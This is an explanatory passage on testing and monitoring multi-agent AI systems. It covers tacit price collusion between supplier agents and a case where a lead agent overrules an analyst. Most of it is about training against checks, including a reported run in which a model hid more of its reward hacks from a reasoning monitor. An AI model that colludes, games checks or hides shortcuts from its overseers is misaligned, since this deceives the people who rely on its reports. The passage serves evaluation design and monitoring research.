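The rule doesn't help with the recall notice, since Buyer had no reason to think anything was missing. The company could instead require Reviewer to announce any recall of a product under discussion, a public commitment of the kind Singh proposed. That works for information whose importance someone foresaw. For other information, a tester can plant a tracer in one agent's files.

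### Collusion without a message

Suppose two suppliers' agents regularly compete to sell 40 laptops to the company, and each laptop costs either supplier 1,000 euros. Both quote 1,200 euros, and the company buys 20 from each. Each supplier earns 20 × 200 = 4,000 euros. Either could have sold all 40 by quoting 1,190 and earned 40 × 190 = 7,600 euros.

If two competing suppliers each cared only about the current sale, they would cut their prices. If neither does so over repeated purchases, they may be colluding tacitly, each keeping its price high because it expects the other to respond to a cut by cutting its price too. They can do this without exchanging messages. A monitor that checks quotes one by one will accept them all, because each quote is permissible by itself.

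Equal high prices aren't proof of collusion either. The laptops may cost the suppliers more than an outsider assumes, or two agents running on the same language model may arrive at the same price independently. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn of a related effect: agents built on similar models can fail in the same way on the same input. They conclude that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection". Even within one organisation, each agent can pursue its own objective sensibly and the combined result can still be poor.

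In the simulated markets of *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, some models colluded as buyers in almost every market when prompts encouraged it, while others consistently refused. Without such prompts, no model colluded. The choice of model therefore mattered more than the market's design. But these results concern only collusion that someone suggested, and the agents' conduct was scored by a model judge, which probably finds collusion more easily when agents discuss it than when they only keep their prices high.

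A test in which the tester controls the private facts can help distinguish tacit collusion from other causes of high prices. The tester sets both suppliers' costs at 1,000 euros, so a high price can't be due to high costs. The tester then compares ordinary runs with runs where both agents learn which purchase is the last. An agent that kept its price at 1,200 only to avoid a later price war then has a reason to undercut its rival. If it undercuts its rival only in the last purchase, tacit collusion is a better explanation than a shared habit of calculating prices. An agent that quotes 1,200 in both conditions may be bad at setting prices.

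### When people disagree about what is right

In other cases, the log contains everything relevant, but people still disagree on the verdict. A common example is an agent that objects to a decision and is overruled.

Some tests establish in advance which agent is right in a disagreement. In a simulated security incident from the same study, an analyst agent had evidence that an attack came through one server, but the lead agent had isolated another. The analyst asked the lead to isolate the server the evidence pointed to. The lead refused and told the analyst to note the conflict in its own report. The scenario defined the analyst's server as the correct one to isolate, so the lead was wrong to overrule the analyst.

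Outside a test, a team can reasonably overrule a reasonable objection. Suppose Reviewer suspects that Model A's batteries are faulty and wants to delay the order, which would cost 2,000 euros. Faulty batteries would cost 10,000 euros, but the chance of a fault is 10%, so waiting avoids an expected loss of only 1,000 euros. On these figures, the company should order now. One time in ten, the batteries will be faulty, and a check based on results will wrongly flag the decision to overrule Reviewer as a mistake. Researchers count suppressed minority answers in debates, but this works only when each question has a known answer.

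The probabilities are also open to dispute, and few logs contain them. A monitor can still check the procedure, such as whether someone with the authority to decide replied to the objection before the order. A model judge can assess whether the reply addressed the evidence, but neither the monitor nor the judge can determine how much risk the company should accept.

Even the verdicts in a published taxonomy can be disputed. In one case, an online marketplace's agent had to decide what to do with a buyer's payment of $428. It could not pay the seller because the buyer and the seller had given different tracking numbers. The policy allowed a refund only if the seller's parcel had gone to the wrong postcode, and the seller's agent claimed that the postcode was right, so the marketplace's agent kept the money on hold. The study counts this as a failure because the claim was false and the marketplace's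 agent had not questioned it. One could also argue that the agent applied the policy correctly to what it had been told, and that the policy should have required proof.

Fairness raises the same difficulty. Suppose a supplier would accept as little as 1,100 euros per laptop and the company would pay up to 1,250. Any price in between benefits both. A price of 1,175 splits the 150-euro gain equally, while 1,240 gives the supplier 140 and the company 10. A loyal agent for the supplier should try to get 1,240, so that price is unfair only by a standard that neither side gave its agent.

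Efficiency is easier to check than fairness. A deal is Pareto efficient if no other deal would make one side better off without making the other worse off. Because the study's testers knew what each side wanted, they could calculate that 73 of 175 valid agreements were inefficient. But efficiency doesn't determine which deal is fair, since prices of 1,175 and 1,240 are both efficient when the two sides are negotiating only the price.

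The remedy is to agree on a criterion before the run. The company could require a person to decide whenever Reviewer objects on safety grounds, and the two sides could commit to the midpoint between their sealed limits. A monitor can then check that everyone kept these commitments, but the criterion may still be a bad one. The midpoint rule, for example, gives both sides a reason to misstate their limits. Reid and colleagues call an assessment valid if it measures what it claims to measure. They recommend comparing evidence from several methods because no single method establishes validity.

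### When a check becomes a training target

Developers can use the result of a check to train an agent, as Elkoussy and Perez did with AgentLTL's compliance score. This is risky when an agent can satisfy the check without behaving better.

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can search this text for signs of reward hacks, which are shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task as intended. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small, non-production training run in which a penalty for these shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. According to the report, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent during training, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model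 didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A rough calculation shows how misleading the reasoning became. Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start and the number rose by the same 26% as the features of the solutions:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

A monitor that read only the reasoning would report about 10% fewer hacks, even though there were actually 26% more. A monitor that counted suspicious words would report an even larger improvement.

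The comparison run suggests that the penalty caused the model to mention hacks less often. When Google kept the penalty from affecting the model's reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end of training as at the start. This doesn't show that the penalty also caused the additional hacks, since training can encourage shortcuts whenever they earn a high score. The evidence comes from two small runs. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the result as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

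Training pressure is one reason for caution. Another is that visible reasoning is becoming weaker evidence of what a model is doing, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute.

The same could happen to messages between agents. Suppose a developer penalises Buyer whenever a judge finds an admission in its messages that it ordered before getting approval. Buyer can avoid the penalty by waiting for approval or by leaving the admission out, and leaving it out is easier. A penalty based on the ordering system's record is safer, because Buyer can't change the time of an order by describing it differently. Even then, Buyer might learn to get approval for a vague request and fill in the details afterwards, which would improve its score without Reviewer approving those details.

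A developer can guard against this by keeping some checks out of training. For example, the developer could train Buyer on the approval rule but hold out a check that compares the approved request with the final order. If Buyer follows the rule more often but mismatches also increase, Buyer has learned to satisfy the rule without serving the rule's purpose.

Reserved checks become less informative with repeated use. When one reveals a fault, developers may revise the prompts or select a new version of the agent until the check passes. After enough rounds, the check has influenced the agent almost as much as if they had used it in training. Developers therefore need new scenarios from time to time, and at least one set of checks whose results don't influence any changes before the final evaluation.
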